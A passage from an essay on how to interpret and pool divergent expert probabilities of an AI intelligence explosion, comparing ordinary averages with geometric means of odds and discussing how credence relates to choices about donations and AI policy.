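Choosing a career has a similar effect. Suppose a thousand students read the arguments for an explosion. Their median estimate is 10%, but by chance about one in six arrives at odds more than five times higher than the median, and another one in six at odds more than five times lower. If only those above 50% go to work on the problem, there will be about 86 specialists, with a median estimate of 64%. An outsider who asks them will hear 64%, even though they read the same arguments as the other students and answered honestly.

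A similar problem arises in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the object is worth. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that rational bidders allow for this by bidding less. A full-time advocate should similarly ask how many able people read the same arguments and went back to their previous work. The 86 may still be right if they read the arguments more carefully than the others, most of whom will have spent much less time on the question.

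Skeptics are also a self-selected group, since few people write at length against an idea unless it annoys them. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that were resolved within a year or two, where predicting little change usually works well. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Experience with such questions may prepare them poorly to forecast an event that has never happened.

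### Averaging 1% and 80%

Combining estimates makes sense only if they are about the same claim. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts their disagreements over AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Averaging makes no sense for definitional disagreements. Clark's 60% is for automated AI research, and Hanson's "under 1%" is for a hostile takeover by one explosively self-improving system, so their average is not an estimate of the probability of any single claim.

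Suppose, though, that a skeptic at 1% and an advocate at 80% mean the same thing by an explosion and deserve equal weight. Their ordinary average is about 40%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20}} \approx 0.20.$$

Odds of 0.20 correspond to a credence of about 17%. The two methods often differ this much when one of the estimates is close to zero.

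| Skeptic | Advocate | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| 1% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 40% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 40% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 26% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary average hardly changes when the skeptic goes from 1% to 0.01%, although he has become a hundred times more confident. It suits a reader who thinks one of the two people understands the matter but can't tell which. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks both have interpreted the same evidence with some error, and that each is as likely to put the odds five times too high as five times too low. It is very sensitive to small probabilities, so one careless skeptic who says 0.01% for effect can lower the result to 2%.

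The methods also handle new evidence differently. Suppose both people accept evidence that triples the odds of an explosion. The skeptic moves to 3% and the advocate to 92%, and their new geometric mean is 38%. Tripling the odds of their old geometric mean, 17%, also gives 38%. The ordinary average of the new estimates is 48%, but tripling the odds of the old average gives 67%. The 67% figure is higher because the advocate expected the evidence more than the skeptic did. A reader who trusted them equally at first should now trust the advocate more, and weighting the average accordingly also gives 67%.

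Neither method determines how many people to include. With three skeptics at 1% and one advocate at 80%, the ordinary average is 21%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 4%. If the three skeptics all rely on Thorstad's paper, they should count as little more than one person. The same applies to three advocates who learned the argument from Yudkowsky.

In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the two groups' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of six, far more than eight weeks of discussion did. The geometric mean seems the better default for people who have studied the same material, provided that the reader first asks anyone with a tiny estimate whether it allows for a flaw in their argument. The skeptic in the previous section moved from 1% to 7% after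 making that allowance. Pooling his 7% with 80% gives 35%, compared with 17% for his original 1%.

### Disagreeing about probability and about action

People can agree about the probability of an explosion and still disagree about what to do, or the other way round. Hanson thought even a 1% risk of a hostile takeover was serious. A skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were far too high.

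Others accepted that the stakes might be vast but still declined to act. Kruel's post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* quotes an interview in which GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, told the Singularity Institute that it accepted many of the Institute's controversial premises but wasn't convinced that the Institute had the right team or approach. GiveWell also rejected the argument that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation, which it considered a case of Pascal's mugging.

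GiveWell's doubt was largely about whether the money would help, so someone who thinks an explosion is likely could share it. Kruel illustrates the difference with two dangers. The first has a 70% chance of killing us, and we have a 0.01% chance of preventing it. The second has a 10% chance of killing us, and we have a 10% chance of preventing it. Working on the first lowers the risk by 0.007 percentage points, while working on the second lowers it by one percentage point, about 140 times as much.

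Kruel also quotes the mathematician John Baez, who said that if he had $100,000 to give away or keep, he would put it into his retirement account. He said it would take him a long time to find a trustworthy project with a small chance of an enormous benefit. He also thought that averages are a good guide to small, repeated bets, but that a person who lives only once may reasonably avoid risk when the stakes are high.

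Baez's caution makes sense for his savings, but when the whole world is at stake, it favors guarding against the risk from AI. One of Kruel's readers observed that humanity has only one habitable planet, so people who don't know what they are doing should be careful with it too. A risk-averse person could therefore refuse to donate to a speculative project and still want AI companies to slow down.

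How much the gap between 1% and 50% matters depends on what an action costs. Suppose every explosion would cause a disaster 1,000 times as bad as a measure is expensive, and the measure would prevent that disaster one time in ten. If an explosion were certain, the measure would be worth 100 times its cost, so it is worth taking at any credence above 1%. A measure with the same benefit but thirty times the cost is worth taking only above 30%. The skeptic at 1% and the advocate at 50% could nearly agree on the first measure but would disagree about the second.

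Field and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews. Researchers who disagreed about whether an explosion was likely almost all favoured making companies more open about their work, for instance by having them report how much of their research they had automated. They were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. Some thought such limits could block useful research or require intrusive surveillance, and people who think an explosion unlikely have less reason to accept those drawbacks.
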